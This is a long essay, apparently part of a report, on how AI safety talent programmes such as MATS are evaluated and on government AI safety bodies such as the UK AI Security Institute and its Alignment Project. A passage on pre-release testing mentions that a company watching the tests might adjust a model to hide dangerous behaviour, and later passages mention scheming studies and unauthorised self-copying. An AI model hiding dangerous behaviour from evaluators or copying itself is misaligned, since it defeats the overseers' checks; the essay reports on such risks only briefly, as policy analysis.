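About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS programme and about 120, or one in 18, received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the application data. An AI model screened the applications and scored the remaining candidates, and mentors then chose from about 600 finalists. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 when he was raising money for the 2026 programmes. That figure excludes the mentors' time, which is unpaid. Kidd counted 446 alumni at that point.

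### How many stay

Kidd also reported that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 were working on AI safety. MATS now puts the figure at 75% for everyone who took part before 2026. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up more than 600 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS. He estimates that about 80% of alumni were still in the field, but calls the result preliminary. He had to judge for himself which jobs counted.

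An earlier survey shows how much results can depend on who replies. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who answered, 78% were doing alignment research, including 29% who were doing it independently rather than in a job or internship. But 54% of alumni did not answer, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 36%, if none of them was still in the field, to about 90%, if all of them were. Looking people up, as Clay did, avoids most of this problem.

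These rates are high for a three-month programme, but spending on AI safety has grown a great deal since the first MATS fellows started in the winter of 2021–22. Coefficient Giving pays for much of MATS and supports many of the non-profits that hire its alumni. Nobody knows how many alumni would stay if it left the field, as MacArthur left nuclear policy.

### The cost of one added person

A high placement rate can be misleading. Suppose a programme costs $3 million and 80 of its 100 participants later work in the field. The cost per person placed is $37,500. But if 60 of those 80 would have entered the field anyway, the programme added only 20 people, at $150,000 each.

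The result changes quickly with the number who would have come anyway:

| Would have entered anyway | Added by the programme | Cost per added person |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | $75,000 |
| 60 | 20 | $150,000 |
| 75 | 5 | $600,000 |

All three programmes could truthfully advertise that 80% of their alumni work in AI safety. Selecting keener applicants would raise that rate but might reduce a programme's real effect.

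Kidd objects that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. The example leaves out this benefit. If the programme brought the other 60 people in six months early, it gained 30 years of work. The 20 added people would supply 600 years over 30-year careers, so the extra speed would hardly matter. But if only five years of useful research remained, they would supply 100 years, and the 30 years gained from speed would be a substantial part of the benefit.

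Nobody knows how many MATS fellows would have entered the field anyway. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend. These people are probably determined to work in the field, and some would have found another way in. Others may have been just as determined but needed the mentor. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

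Alumni also gave different answers when MATS's 2025 survey asked how the programme had helped them: 32 respondents chose better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional contacts. New skills make someone more useful to the field. A stronger CV saves employers some of the work of choosing, but its only other effect may be to help someone beat another good candidate.

### What the funder's surveys found

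Coefficient Giving's main published evidence that its programmes change careers comes from two surveys. In the autumn of 2020 the organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed about 200 people, most of whom worked on or were interested in improving the long-term future. It mostly invited people its staff or advisers already knew. The second survey, in 2023, had 329 respondents, including employees of AI companies, staff of safety organisations and promising people early in their careers.

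The 2023 survey asked respondents to list, in their own words, the four influences that had mattered most to their career. Answers could be anything from a partner to natural curiosity, and Coefficient Giving's staff sorted them into groups. Sixty per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the capacity-building team was funding.

| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
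|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The online course later run by BlueDot | 5 | 2% |

University groups did remarkably well in the survey, given that students run most of them. MATS and the online course barely appeared, but both were new in 2023 and had trained few people. The survey is therefore stronger evidence for the student groups and careers advice of the 2010s than for the courses and fellowships that now get much of the funding.

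The survey covered only people in or near the field, so it cannot show how often a programme works. If 20 respondents credit a university group, the group may have had 40 members, half of whom entered the field, or 2,000 members, of whom 1,980 lost interest. The survey also missed anyone who might have worked on AI safety but stayed away because they disliked the local group.

A respondent can also name an influence they didn't need. A student who would have found the field through Yudkowsky's writing may still put the university group first, because that is where they made friends. Respondents also knew that the funder paid for many of these programmes. Some worked for organisations that relied on its grants, or hoped to apply for one, and may have given the programmes too much credit. The open question reduced this problem, since respondents had no list of grantees to tick.

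The survey is still useful because Coefficient Giving learned from it that these programmes were a common way into the field, which they would need to be to have a large effect. If hardly anyone there had mentioned them, Coefficient Giving would have had good reason to stop funding them.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey to support a stronger claim, that AI safety would have grown much less without active field-building. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that better chatbots caused some of the growth. But field-building programmes and public interest in AI grew over the same period, so a headcount cannot separate their effects. 80,000 Hours was also one of the programmes that respondents credited.

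### Missing comparisons with rejected applicants

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked what 17 programmes had published, including MATS, BlueDot and Anthropic's fellowship. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave its full cost per outcome.

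Some of the most impressive figures had the least support. BlueDot claimed that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without defining an impactful role or explaining how it had counted them. The claim by LASR Labs, a London research programme, that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in the field appeared only in recruitment posts. Kairos, which supports student groups and runs a remote mentoring programme, raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" covering about 80 people. Anthropic gives a clearer figure, reporting that more than 65% of its 200-plus fellows have published work from the fellowship, but this does not establish the programme's effect because it does not show what they would have published elsewhere.

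AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only programme that had published a full outside assessment. Its assessor estimated that the camp turned 5 to 10% of participants into AI safety researchers. If the camp had no effect on anyone who didn't answer the survey, the figure was 1.6%, or 4 people out of 249. These figures are not comparable with MATS's 75%, which counts everyone who is now in the field, because the camp's assessor tried to count only people who became researchers because of the camp.

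Thomas-Walters proposes using the scores that programmes already give applicants to compare people who narrowly won a place with people who narrowly missed one. If 70% of the first group and 50% of the second worked in AI safety 18 months later, the programme probably raised the chance of doing so by about 20 percentage points for people near the admission line. An evaluator could find most of the outcomes on LinkedIn, without a survey. Many programmes are too small to do this alone. LASR takes 12 to 16 people at a time, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

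The comparison would probably be reasonable at MATS, judging by its records. In three earlier intakes, the information in applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows. A coding test predicted who got in, but not how well they did. These results make selection look slightly worse than it was, because mentors rated only the people they had admitted, who were probably more alike than the whole applicant pool.

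MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports, however, that 569 people, about 26% of applicants for summer 2026, had applied before. Some narrowly rejected applicants will get into MATS the next time, or into another fellowship. An evaluator who used them as a comparison group would be comparing MATS with later training or a rival programme rather than with no training, and might underestimate what training achieves.

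Organisers raised another difficulty in their replies to Thomas-Walters. One who had worked with ML4Good, which runs short training camps, said that most of the benefit of a group of 15 came from its best three people, so comparing the fifteenth person with the sixteenth would miss it. Thomas-Walters answered that the best three were also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are plausible, and a study of people near the admission cutoff cannot show which matters more. It would still help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places.

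Kidd would welcome independent evaluation and said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's effects in detail but had not published the results. He opposed choosing fellows by lottery, saying that mentors volunteer their time and want to pick their own fellows, and that the field may have only a few years before AI overtakes human abilities. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up past applicants, which would not affect who gets a place. ML4Good published its own impact assessment after the audit appeared and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next intake.

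### A randomised trial from another cause

The closest thing to a randomised test comes from Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work improving the lives of animals. Its *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports two trials of methods that existential-risk groups also use. In one, the charity randomly offered a one-hour careers call to 68 of 134 applicants. In the other, it offered a nine-week online course to 161 of 321. It told the rest that it could not help them.

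Six months later, people who had received an offer reported more changes to their careers and plans than those who had not. The charity saw this as tentative evidence that both services worked. But many people had stopped answering, especially in the groups that received nothing, and those who remained may not have been comparable. Another research group, Rethink Priorities, reanalysed the data and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. Only 42 of the 161 people offered the course finished it.

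The charity also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn, so that it did not have to rely on survey responses. Those results looked promising too, although a follow-up of a year or less was too short for most people to act on a new plan. The trials show that a small organisation can randomise careers advice cheaply, but that it needs more participants and a longer follow-up to learn much. They cannot show whether the same advice would work for someone considering AI safety.

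### What recruits risked

The multiplier argument is based on what a recruit adds to the field, and leaves out what happens to the recruit if the job or grant falls through. The FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation opened in February 2022, showed this risk. Within months it had become one of the largest sources of money for work on existential risk. It made grants quickly, including to individuals who wanted to change careers. On 10 November 2022, as FTX collapsed, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants.

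Some people had already made plans that depended on that money. Others had received it and worried that the bankrupt company's creditors would want it back. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for help, but it also became more selective and paused most new commitments in this area for a time. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and the organisation supporting many effective altruism student groups, later agreed to return about $27 million.

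Nobody appears to have counted how many recruits left because of the collapse. Seven of the 329 people in the 2023 survey named the Future Fund among their main influences, so some of those it had helped were still involved. The survey would have missed anyone who had left. Bergal cites Bankman-Fried's actions as one of the substantial harms of this kind of work, but still thinks the work has done far more good than harm overall.

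Recruiters also asked people to take the risk of leaving a job to start a field-building project. One reader of Bergal's article suggested that Coefficient Giving insure these people by paying them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they failed and could not find decent work. The reader thought the funder would rarely have to pay for long, because people this able could easily find another job. If so, the funder could take on this risk at little cost.

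### Recruiting on campus

In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that wealthy donors connected with effective altruism, chiefly Open Philanthropy, were funding AI safety groups at Stanford and other elite universities. Critics argued that the money was drawing talented students towards imagined catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also objected that a few rich people could decide what ambitious students worried about.

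Companies and banks recruit at the same universities, usually with more money, so criticism of the student groups' methods is stronger than criticism of recruiting itself. A student group offers friends, meals and retreats as well as arguments, and a first-year student may find it hard to disagree with people who have become their whole social life. This closeness also makes the groups effective. Kaufman remembers thinking that the people in his reading group were "extremely cool".

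People inside the movement have also complained about pressure. One reader of Bergal's article had met dozens of people with years of experience in other good causes who seemed to feel they had to work on AI, whatever their skills. Someone defending Kairos replied that the organisation words its rejection emails to point some applicants towards other work, while trying not to discourage able people who lack confidence. They added that AI safety now needs managers, recruiters and policy specialists as well as researchers. Another reader knew two doctors who had moved from public health into AI risk and were doing exceptional work. Two successes are little evidence of how many people should make that move, which also takes doctors away from public health.

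Campus groups could answer some of these criticisms by telling newcomers how few of them will find a job in the field. This might also improve recruitment, since people who join on a false promise tend to leave disappointed. Some people who took early BlueDot courses expected to become researchers after a few more steps, but then could not get into MATS or a similar programme.

### Too few mentors and jobs

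MATS describes AI safety as one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges, but it turns away about 94% of applicants. Both can be true if the field lacks experienced people more than beginners. Weronika Żurek, whose review Thomas-Walters cites, found shortages of senior mentors, experienced managers, field-builders and grantmakers. Kidd agrees that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows.

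Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice the usual estimate of how many people worked on AI safety in 2025. If three-quarters of the fellows wanted to stay, the field would need roughly 1,500 to 1,900 new places in a year. The real need is smaller because some people complete more than one fellowship. In Clay's data, 11% did another after the one he was studying. A second fellowship may be useful training or a way to fill time until a job appears.

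A shortage of jobs has discouraged some alumni. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey had applied for suitable jobs for years and had begun to doubt that it was worth continuing. They had also tried living on short-term grants but found it too stressful. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, contains template letters that organisations can use to direct unsuccessful applicants towards other ways to learn and contribute.

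When jobs are scarce, a fellowship's graduate is also more likely to take a post that an equally good candidate would have filled. Thomas-Walters found almost no evidence on how often this happens. The closest evidence came from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which its headhunting had led an organisation to hire someone it was not otherwise considering. A programme could ask its graduates' employers whom they would have hired instead.

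Medical schools were hiring when the NIH trainees finished, but AI safety funders have to create many of the jobs themselves. Beyond some point, putting another $40,800 towards the salary of a mentor or the founder of a new research group would do more good than funding one more fellowship, though nobody has measured where that point is.

### Training when AI may soon do the research

As of 2026, some forecasters expect AI systems to do most AI research by about 2028, and many others in the field expect this in the early 2030s. If they are right, the multiplier argument is much weaker. Suppose only three years of useful human research remain. A recruiter who spends one of them persuading a friend gains at most two years of the friend's work, so recruiting adds research time on average only if the chance of success is better than 1 in 2, instead of 1 in 39.

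One reader of Bergal's article guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never be as good at research as the best AI systems, and would already spend less on the earliest stages of recruitment. Bergal agrees that this counts against programmes for secondary-school pupils, but she often sees people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of first getting involved, though she is most likely to notice the quickest cases. Hobbhahn took much longer, founding Apollo eight years after someone gave him a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015.

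Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon favour fellowships over doctorates. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish in 2031, whereas a MATS fellow can be looking for a job after three months. Two things reduce this advantage. Doctoral students do research long before they graduate, and a short fellowship works best for people who already have most of the skills, since 12 weeks is too short to train a good programmer.

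Long training can still be worthwhile for someone who is unsure about the forecasts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that human research stops mattering in 2028 and a 50% chance that it matters until 2051. Someone who finishes a doctorate in 2031 would then have an average of ten years of useful research ahead (half of 20). Funders who take the early date seriously may reply that a year of work before 2028 is worth far more than a year in the 2040s, because the danger would be closer and the field smaller. But if everyone trains for only three months and the forecasts prove wrong, the field will be even shorter of experienced mentors in the 2030s than it is now.

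Work outside research may stay useful for longer. The reader who doubted that newcomers could catch up thought this mattered much less in policy and public communication, since governments will presumably still want to hear from people. Another reader thought most of the field's benefit already came from helping people understand what was happening with AI, rather than from technical results. A third expected Anthropic's employees to start giving large sums to AI safety soon, and thought people able to use that money well would then be scarcer than the money. Because new programmes take time to set up, this reader wanted funders to start setting them up at once.

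## Governments hire and fund AI safety researchers, 2021 to 2026

Graduates of training fellowships need jobs, and since 2023 the British government has created more than 100 technical ones at its AI Security Institute. In June 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived to chair the task force that became the institute. In a progress report the government published later that year, he recalled that when he arrived, the science department employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate in April to join.

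The AI Security Institute began with £100 million of public money. Its budget is now £66 million a year, and it has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, according to its *About* page. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

Money was the state's main advantage over foundations in American biodefence, but it is not obviously the British government's main advantage in AI safety. The institute's £66 million is about $88 million, while Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team alone gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Unlike a foundation, the British government had a prime minister who could invite the heads of three AI companies to Downing Street and make requests of them.

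### Access without authority

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each agreed with Rishi Sunak to let British officials test new models before release. Sunak announced in June that the companies would give "early or priority access", but nobody had yet settled what that access would include. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the negotiations that followed. Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone could use to run a copy. The companies refused because they had spent millions of dollars guarding the weights against theft, and if they gave them to one government, others would ask too. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run the tests they wanted by chatting with the models.

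The tests would still run on the companies' own computers. A company that could watch the tests might adjust its model to hide dangerous behaviour, so the companies agreed not to log them or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed not to enter classified information. They ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that can plan advanced experiments with a harmless virus can also plan them with a dangerous one.

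By March 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, all of which were fixed before OpenAI released the model. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test Mythos, and published its findings within six days of Anthropic's announcement.

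Non-profits such as Apollo Research have tested unreleased models too, but a government can do so with help from intelligence officers who know what an attacker would need, and with computing power that few charities could afford.

The tests can find dangers but cannot rule them out. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of testing was not strong enough to do so, and that some of the necessary experiments could only happen inside the companies. It is unclear how much the companies tell the institute about building their models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers get no information about how the top models are trained, but the institute says it has "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches. Perhaps some companies share more than others, or the access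 concerns safeguards more than training.

Unlike a foundation, a state can also make laws, but Britain has not passed any to support the institute's work. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful AI. In May 2026 the institute still had no regulatory power, so it could not delay a release or force a company to fix anything. It also has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, which Irving told TIME was hard to avoid while their cooperation was voluntary.

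The institute's staff have direct access to politicians, whereas MacArthur's nuclear grantees rarely met the presidents and ministers who made the decisions. Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at FHI and OpenAI, was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time. On 30 November 2026 the current prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the warning alongside the institute's finding that today's safety methods have "significant limitations". Leung argues that only governments can legitimately make decisions about such risks on the public's behalf. Many people who distrust private donors would agree, but the institute keeps much of its research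 private, which makes it hard for the public to check.

### Competing with AI companies for staff

The task force found it hardest to persuade leading researchers to work for the government, Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reported in 2023. Companies paid much more, and researchers expected to learn more there. The institute's first job advertisements offered £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, according to The Stack.

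The AI Security Institute raises pay by adding a "technical allowance" to the base salary. *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, lists a base salary of £39,850 and an allowance of £25,150 to £35,150 for the lowest grade. At the highest grade, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, for a total of £145,000. The employer also pays 28.97% of the base salary, but not of the allowance, into a pension, which is worth about £21,600 a year at the highest grade. The job falls outside the pay framework for ordinary digital staff in the civil service.

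The top of the advertised range has risen by only £10,000 since 2023, while some of the institute's staff have turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Leung took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI in October 2023. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest, a choice he called "expensive". Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 to nearly $900 billion by May 2026.

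For these people, the main obstacle to switching was the loss of pay rather than the need to learn a new subject. The pay cut may also affect who takes the jobs, since anyone who accepts such a large one to work for a government probably already cares a good deal about the risks and might have worked on them elsewhere.

Security vetting also limits recruitment. The advertised post required a clearance, and applicants for that clearance should normally have lived in Britain for five years. But the institute can hire people of any nationality for some posts. Xander Davies, an American who joined after studying at Harvard, leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards.

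### Who was new to the field

Hogarth measured the task force's early progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience with the most advanced AI. Rajkumar had three years. The team had more than 50 eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived and 150 by October 2023, according to Hogarth in *Frontier AI Taskforce*. The total is a sensible measure of what the government could do, but a poor measure of whether the field had grown. Hiring a physicist who had never worked on AI would have brought someone new into the field without raising the total, while hiring a safety researcher from OpenAI would have raised it by several years without adding anyone to the field.

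Several senior recruits had already worked on AI safety or governance. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led a team at OpenAI and an alignment team at DeepMind before joining the government. Leung had worked on AI governance for years. David Krueger, who advised the task force on its research plans while at Cambridge, was already an AI safety researcher.

Others had moved further. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in May 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. Computer Weekly reported that Yarin Gal, an Oxford machine-learning researcher, became the task force's first research director. Of the two current research directors, Pawan Mudigonda had worked on AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that designs algorithms, and Christopher Summerfield runs an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information. In 2025 Summerfield led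 the group of scientists who warned that studies of scheming could repeat the mistakes of research on ape language. Besides adding to the headcount, a recruit from outside may therefore question habits that insiders no longer notice.

The institute does not appear to have published how many of its technical staff worked on AI safety before they joined. But even hiring someone who already works in the field can enlarge it indirectly. When Irving left DeepMind, the company could appoint someone else to lead his team, and that person's old employer could then hire a replacement too. The new job eventually brings one person into the field, but only if every employer in the chain fills its vacancy. The scarcity of jobs for fellowship graduates suggests that many people were ready to fill junior vacancies, though far fewer could have replaced someone like Irving.

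The AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical staff in the spring of 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and more than 100 by March 2026. The usual estimate of the field's size, from September 2025, included 50 people at the institute. If the estimate's other figures are roughly right, about one in seven technical AI safety researchers now works for the British government. Not all of them work on existential risk, since the institute also studies how chatbots change people's political opinions, for example.

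### The Alignment Project

In the summer of 2025 the institute began funding outside research through the Alignment Project, a fund that started with £15 million. Alignment means getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

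By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had made its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Applicants could ask for up to £1 million. If the 60 projects had shared the whole fund, the average would have been £450,000, far more than the roughly $160,000 that a typical research project received in the 2015 competition. The institute also invited proposals from subjects such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. Specialists could therefore apply skills they already had, which should reduce the switching cost that Myers found among biomedical scientists.

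Some of the money comes from companies and philanthropic funders. The AI Security Institute lists backers that include the Canadian and Australian governments, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic help to fund the institute's grants while the institute tests their models. This does not show that they influence which projects win, and the researchers who receive the money may be freer to criticise the companies than the companies' employees are. But the institute already depended on these companies for access to their models, and the funding gives it another reason to avoid a quarrel with them.

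A new public laboratory has a similar arrangement on a larger scale. In October 2026 the government announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab to help detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models, though the credits probably cost the companies much less than that to provide.

When the government announced the first Alignment Project grants, it also promised a second round. By late summer 2026 applications were closed, and the AI Security Institute wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely" to run a similar programme that year, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. A scientist who had begun to learn the subject to apply for the second round would have had to wait or look elsewhere. It is too early to say whether the first 60 teams will keep working on alignment when their grants run out.

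### ARIA stops a programme because AI improved

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) pays for speculative research that other funders might consider too risky. In 2024 it launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, under David Dalrymple, a mathematician and computer scientist known as davidad. He wanted AI systems to help design controls for systems such as power grids, along with mathematical proofs that the controls would keep those systems within safe limits. People would check the proofs, which is much easier than understanding the AI.

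One part of the programme developed the mathematical tools, and another, Technical Area 2, was to develop the machine learning that would use them. Its main phase was due to run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027, according to ARIA's call for proposals. DevelopmentAid's grants listing, *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), puts the budget at £18 million, all for a single team that would build a new organisation around the work.

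ARIA cancelled this phase in the autumn of 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an interview with ARIA (2025), the programme's director said the last four or five leading models had improved so quickly that he now expected companies to develop many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had told a colleague that he would probably not choose any of the applicants. The agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping the phase immediately.

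The forecast looks reasonable so far. By August 2026 the AI Security Institute described models that could work independently for days with increasing reliability. Paying a team for two years to build something that companies would soon sell would have wasted public money. ARIA was also doing what the government set it up to do, since its chair considers redirecting funding from projects that fail to be good stewardship.

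However, the decision shows a risk to researchers who are steered into a fast-moving field. They may have spent months planning an organisation that a funder no longer wants, through no fault of their own. A university that had created a professorship for them could not have withdrawn it so quickly, but it might have kept them working on a problem where they were no longer needed.

ARIA moved its effort to the mathematical tools. Dalrymple, the programme's founding director, then handed it over to Nora Ammann, previously its technical specialist, who has written a revised plan. The programme has lost about a third of its intended spending. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, its first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is unclear whether the programme still steers researchers towards existential risk. Secure software and reliable chips would be useful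 if people lost control of an AI system, but plenty of engineers would work on them without thinking about that danger.

### The National Science Foundation and Canada

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) issued a call for proposals devoted to AI safety, called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Stuart Russell had once urged the agency to mention the subject in its calls. The programme offered $20 million, part of it from Open Philanthropy, for research on AI systems that engineers could show, with high confidence, to be safe. The NSF announced $10.9 million of grants that November and took another round of applications in early 2024.

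This arrangement gave Open Philanthropy access to the National Science Foundation (NSF)'s reviewers and to professors who might never have applied to a private donor with ties to effective altruism. An NSF grant also counts for more than a private one when a university considers someone for promotion. The agency got extra money for a subject it wanted to support. But a private donor had helped decide what a public agency would ask scientists to study, though the agency's reviewers still judged the proposals.

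If the first projects last three years, as many of the agency's grants do, they are only now ending, so nobody can yet measure whether the work persists. Researchers could start by comparing what the winners and the applicants who narrowly missed out publish over the next few years.

Canada chose a smaller version of the British model and relied more on universities. In November 2024 it opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's budget. Of the total, C$27 million went to a research programme run by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that already supported many of the country's AI professors. This is a cheap way to reach established scientists, who keep their university posts and can return to other subjects. The British approach costs more per person but gives the government its own experts.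 Canada's institute and CIFAR also put money into the Alignment Project, a British funding competition.

### Experts lent to Congress and federal agencies

Senators voting on AI bills need advice from people who understand the technology, but few congressional offices can afford to hire them. Fellowships give offices an expert, usually for a year or two, whose salary someone else pays. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress this way since 1973.

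Open Philanthropy started a technology policy fellowship in 2021. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that opened in 2022 with Open Philanthropy as its main early funder, developed the model further. Horizon looks for people who know about AI, biosecurity or other new technologies, teaches them how government works and helps them find a place in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. Unlike the British institute, it places people alongside those who write the rules, so one fellow could have more influence than a much larger research grant.

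In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working on AI policy in Senate offices and federal departments while Congress was considering its first major AI laws. Critics argued that Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants, was in effect buying influence over lawmakers. Like the critics of campus recruiting, they feared that attention would shift away from harms AI was already causing. Some also suspected that strict licensing of advanced AI would protect established companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had links to Open Philanthropy.

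Horizon replied that it did not tell fellows which policies to support and that they worked for the offices that chose them. This answers the charge that the donor gives orders, but not the worry about selection. A programme that recruits people concerned about advanced AI will supply offices with advisers who share that concern, even if nobody instructs them. An office can turn a candidate down, but it may have no money to hire a different expert.

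Politico reported two months later that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also helping to fund AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. If Horizon closed, some offices might rely on fellows whose sponsors sell the technology, and others would have no AI fellows. Congress could solve this problem by paying for its own technical staff, which would also show how much offices value the fellows they now get for free.

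### What survived a change of government

Sunak lost the general election in July 2024, less than a year after founding the British institute, but the new Labour government kept it. On 14 February 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change put off people who hold a broad view of AI safety, but it had little effect on the institute's work on existential risk. The institute still studies whether AI systems behave as people intend, whether they could copy themselves without permission and how people might keep control of them.

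The institute has since outlasted a second prime minister, Keir Starmer, who was still in office in May 2026. By September Burnham had replaced him and made Leung vice-chair of the institute and a security adviser to his AI task force, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The promise of another £120 million came a month later. The director, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI and now works under a Labour government.

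The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Paul Christiano, one of the winners of the 2015 grant competition, was among its first senior recruits. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before release. Donald Trump's election that November put its future in doubt. Its director left in February 2025, and in June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

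The centre's purpose changed more than the British institute's. The department wanted it to be the AI industry's main contact in government and to resist foreign rules that the department considered a burden on American companies. The centre was also to keep testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2026 it was due to receive about $10 million, roughly a ninth of the British institute's budget. The Star reported in May that year that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that resembled the British approach.

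Neither the Alignment Project's missing second round nor ARIA's cancellation followed a change of governing party. The British institute has lasted better than its promises to outside researchers, probably because ministers had come to rely on its advice. But it has existed for only three years, and NIAID's biodefence programme lasted two decades before its leaders turned against it.

It is also unclear how many researchers stay, as no retention rate for the early technical staff seems to be public. Hogarth, Leung and Nate Burnikell, now the chief strategy officer, have been at the institute since 2023, but it has had at least three directors. Some staff describe their time in government as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. One person who helped set up the institute is now founding an AI startup in San Francisco, according to CEPA.

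## The dispute over who chooses the questions, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, critics inside and outside the field have argued that a few funders with a shared outlook decide which dangers count as serious and which ways of studying them count as respectable. Most of the private money for AI safety comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through Coefficient Giving. Voters have no power over private donors like them, though they can remove the ministers who decide what a public AI institute studies.

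### How much of the money comes from one funder

Manifund, a website where donors can fund public proposals, lists the main philanthropic funders of AI safety in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November. It shows that Coefficient Giving granted $409 million in 2025, about 72% of the roughly $566 million total from all listed funders with a figure for that year. Longview Philanthropy came second with $60 million.

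On the list, Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of the $1.85 billion expected for 2026, or 54%. Both numbers are rough. The $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, not only AI. The total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and had not yet published a list of these grants. Without that money, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%. The list also counts some money twice, because funders give through one another, and leaves out most government spending and the AI companies' own research. No similar estimate seems to exist for existential risk as a whole.

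When one funder supplies most of the money, its hesitation can hold back the whole field. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures supply a "concentrated share" of the philanthropic money and that other funders could correct their blind spots. For example, it says that as AI improved, its staff came to think that technical safety research had become more valuable, but they were slow to act and later had to catch up. In the meantime, a much smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for some of that work.

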